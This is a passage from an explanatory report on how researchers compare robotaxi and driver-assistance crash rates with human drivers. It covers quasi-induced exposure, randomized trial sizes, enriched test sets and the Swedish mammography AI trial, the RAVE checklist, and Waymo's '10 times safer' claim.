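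Jang applied this to rear-end crashes above a fixed level of severity. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1.000, because each crash has one of each. For driverless cars, the ratio was 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23, so they hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. The ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 under other definitions of a reportable crash. Excluding Waymo's cars, the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

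The method works only if both groups are struck equally often per mile. What it measures is:

striking ratio = rate ratio for striking others ÷ rate ratio for being struck

Suppose a fleet hits others as often as human drivers do, but brakes so abruptly that others hit it twice as often. Its ratio of hitting others to being hit is then 1 / 2 = 0.5 times the human ratio, so its abrupt braking makes it look twice as careful.

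Waymo's researchers consider the method "likely ill-suited" to automated driving for this reason. Scanlon and colleagues explain that it came from studies of narrower technologies. For example, researchers testing automatic braking for pedestrians counted how often equipped cars were rear-ended, assuming the braking system would not affect this. Even that assumption is doubtful, since a later study with real mileage found that cars with automatic braking may be rear-ended slightly less often. An automated driving system controls everything the car does, so it is hard to name a type of crash it does not affect. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that being hit from behind was about twice as common for early test cars as for conventional ones.

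Jang tested for this bias by checking whether automated cars were unusually likely to be stationary when they were rear-ended. They were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and he concludes that the data do not show the bias. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car that brakes too hard may be hit while it is still slowing down, which would lower the stationary share.

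Waymo's mileage allows a better test. Teoh and colleagues found per-mile ratios for Waymo of 0.09 for hitting another vehicle from behind and 0.60 for being hit. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.15, so quasi-induced exposure would have shown an 85% advantage, when the advantage per mile was 91%. Scanlon and colleagues are right that being struck is not a neutral measure of driving, but in this case the error would have made Waymo look slightly worse.

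The sample is small, with 2 crashes in one role and 13 in the other. Still, to explain away Jang's ratio of 0.121, other drivers would have to rear-end automated cars about eight times as often per mile as they do human-driven ones, or more than four times as often at the upper end of his interval. That is implausible for Waymo, so the method supports the conclusion that its cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead. The result is much weaker for companies that publish no mileage, which need the method most, and the method does not estimate anyone's total crash rate.

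### Why robotaxi trips are hard to randomize

Matching can balance only recorded differences between the groups, while random assignment also balances unrecorded ones. If a coin toss decides who gets the automated system, drunk passengers, foggy nights and badly designed intersections will be equally common in both groups, apart from chance variation. Any difference in crashes larger than chance would explain is then due to the assignment.

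A ride-hailing app could assign each request at random to a robotaxi or a human driver. Both would then serve the same kinds of passengers in the same neighborhoods at the same hours. Some customers would refuse the car assigned to them, so researchers would have to compare trips by the car assigned rather than the car taken. Otherwise, customers' choices would make the groups differ again. The empty miles between trips would still differ, because each company decides where its cars wait. Pedestrians and other drivers would also bear part of the risk without having agreed to join a trial.

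Such a trial would be feasible for injuries but impractical for deaths. At the human injury-crash rate in the IIHS study, 1.49 per million miles, each group would need very roughly 12 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting an 80% reduction. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 240 million miles per group. For fatal crashes, detecting even an 80% reduction would take about 800 million miles per group.

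The trial would also test only whether a given trip is safer in a robotaxi than with a human ride-hail driver. It could not show what happens when cheap robotaxis lead people to take trips they would not otherwise have made. To learn that, officials would have to randomize whole districts or launch dates, and only a few cities are available for such a trial.

Driver assistance would be easier to test. A manufacturer could offer the feature free to a random half of its owners and compare crashes over all the miles each half drives, whether or not the system is on. Owners could still choose when to use it, but their choices would no longer bias the comparison.

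The security writer Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon's newspaper essay in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that compares Waymo's record to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment worked so well. Doctors can stop a trial on a striking result because patients were assigned to the treatment at random. Waymo chose where its cars would drive, so a large difference between its record and that of human drivers does not by itself rule out other explanations.

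### Enriched test sets in medicine

Only a few women in every thousand who attend breast screening have cancer, so a test on ordinary mammograms needs a huge number of images. Researchers have often used enriched sets instead, which contain a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening does. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used 13,896 examinations, of which 1,254 (9%) involved cancer.

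Enrichment makes a positive result look more reliable than it would be in practice. At one threshold, the Norwegian software caught 68.3% of the cancers and correctly cleared 97.6% of the healthy women. About three in four of the examinations it flagged in the enriched set would contain a cancer, compared with about one in six in a screening program with 7 cancers per 1,000 women.

The test setting may also change how people perform. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarizes a review that used a standard score for distinguishing cancers from healthy images. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In studies where radiologists read a prepared set of images, AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. In studies that compared AI with radiologists' decisions during actual screening, the two performed about equally, possibly because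 radiologists read less well in an experiment, where no patient depends on them.

Medical studies also have to choose a human baseline. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* avoided enriching its sample with cancer cases by using 257,671 mammograms from consecutive screening in a Danish region. A single radiologist caught 63.7% of the cancers, while two readers, with a further decision when they disagreed, caught 73.9%. A program that caught 70% would detect more cancers than a single radiologist but fewer than the two-reader process that patients get.

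Waymo's simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes resemble an enriched set, since every case contains an emergency.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial, known as MASAI, used random assignment instead of test sets. It assigned 105,915 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The software sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

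| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Because the women were randomly assigned to groups, differences in age or family history are unlikely to explain the gain.

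The trial left open how much the extra detection helps patients. The best available evidence is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published figures imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without it, the other 1.2 might have turned up at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat, or might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favors the first possibility because most of the additional tumors were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can settle the question,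 and none of these outcomes measures deaths.

The result also comes from one workflow in one program. Two other prospective studies tested different uses of AI, and pooling all three gives a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. The review that calculated this figure advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. Non-randomized studies elsewhere also found higher detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark after AI was introduced, and that it was 5.7 per 1,000 without AI and 6.7 with it in a German study of 463,094 women.

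### The RAVE checklist

Randomized trials of robotaxis are unlikely soon, so observational studies need to be done well. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing the crash records of automated fleets with a human baseline. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its fifteen authors came from universities, insurers, IIHS and companies including Waymo and Cruise.

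| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity (1–5) | Align the crash and mileage data; reduce bias and, where doubt remains, understate the automated system's safety; prefer outcomes that can be measured directly; consider adjusting outcomes where raw data fall short; quantify uncertainty |
| Transparency (6–10) | Name all data sources; describe what each group contains; describe the deployment; document every step; disclose limitations |
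| Interpretation (11–15) | Build on earlier research and justify the scope; ask a specific question; keep conclusions within the design; be careful when moving between levels of severity; report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash |

The checklist marks each detailed item as "required" or "recommended". It requires matching the units and dealing with differences in reporting, but only recommends dealing with differences in exposure, such as roads and hours. That seems too lenient, given that location alone changed San Francisco's expected crash rate by 38%. The reason may be that the necessary mileage often does not exist.

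The advice to understate automated safety is also debatable. It protects the public from a false claim of safety, which is usually the worse mistake. But a regulator deciding whether to delay a fleet needs the best estimate, and a deliberately low one could hold back a fleet that is safer than the drivers it would replace. The checklist's other suggestion, to show how the result changes under different assumptions, is a better way both to protect the public and to inform the regulator.

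### Testing "10 times safer"

Axios reported in 2026 that Waymo describes its robotaxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The claim is based on data from more than 220 million driverless miles, which show 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The checklist shows where the slogan goes beyond the data.

Scanlon and colleagues give "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" as an example of a question that is too broad. "Safer" could refer to any kind of crash. A better question would specify the outcome, the streets and the comparison drivers.

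The underlying analysis aligns the Waymo and human groups well. It counts crashed vehicles in both groups and adjusts for where Waymo drives, though not for the time of day. Because of the location adjustment, it compares Waymo with people driving on surface streets in the same cities, not with "the average human driver" in the country.

There were only 3 serious crashes against 50 expected, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 6 to about 80 times fewer. "More than 10 times fewer" is the most likely reading, but the true difference could be smaller.

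The multiple depends on the severity of the crashes counted. A 94% reduction in serious crashes means about 17 times fewer. Waymo's 82% reduction in all injury crashes means between 5 and 6 times fewer, and the IIHS figure of 68% for police-reportable crashes means about 3 times fewer. A reader cannot tell from the claim that it applies to only some of these outcomes.

Comparing crashes per mile as multiples exaggerates small differences between good records. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 50 crashes, going from "10 times safer" to "20 times safer" doubles the multiple but prevents only 2.5 more crashes, reducing the total from 5 to 2.5.

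A version that met these points would read: over 220 million driverless miles, Waymo reported about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where local drivers would have had about 50, a reduction of 94% with a likely range of 82% to 99%. The checklist can't be used to test whether the count of 3 is complete. It covers how researchers handle and report their data, so a company that left out a crash could still follow every recommendation.

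### The data that are still missing

The largest gap in reporting is still mileage, which the federal order does not require developers to disclose. Scanlon and colleagues argue that developers should publish it even if the law does not require it. Teoh and colleagues want mileage reporting to be mandatory, with totals broken down by month, location and whether a human was supervising. Waymo told Axios that it supports stronger reporting requirements. California's public reports on test vehicles already include annual mileage, so a national rule would have a precedent.

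Monthly mileage by city would let anyone calculate a crash rate for every company, but it would not show how many of those miles were driven on freeways, at night or without passengers. Companies would have to publish more detailed totals to allow adjustments for those differences. Waymo already publishes its mileage by small map squares, which protects passengers' privacy better than publishing records of individual trips would.

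Teoh and colleagues also list repairs to the crash reports themselves:

- Mark one main record for each crash, so that researchers do not have to hunt for duplicates. In 2023, two crashes each involved a pair of Cruise cars, which the current numbering handles badly.
- Use the injury scale and crash types of other federal databases, and standard codes for damage such as a dented panel or a broken sensor.
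- Record who was driving at the moment of impact, and separate remote steering from remote advice.
- Forbid companies to redact an entire description.

Researchers also have to collect the human data from each state, because one national database covers only fatal crashes and another covers all police-reported crashes but cannot be narrowed to a single city or state. California's files often lack coordinates.

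The damage thresholds in the amended federal order should greatly reduce the number of trivial crashes that researchers must sort through. But they don't address unreported human crashes, and the order still doesn't require companies to report mileage.

Congress could require companies to report their mileage, but Axios reported in July 2026 that legislation on automated vehicles had stalled. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository as part of its policy framework. The repository would help researchers calculate crash rates only if companies had to submit their mileage as well as their crashes.

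The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is in the early stages of developing a standard for these studies, ISO/NP TS 25536, which the RAVE checklist helped to prompt. A common method could stop researchers from comparing counts of crashes with counts of crashed vehicles and make results from different countries easier to combine. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them, so this one would not by itself make a company release anything.

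Companies that fear exposing their mileage to rivals can share it through a third party. In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, carmakers that together hold nearly 70% of the US market give the government data on driver assistance through MITRE, a nonprofit that holds the data and hides the companies' identities. This has produced large studies based on real mileage. For robotaxis, though, hiding the companies' identities would also hide the differences between operators.
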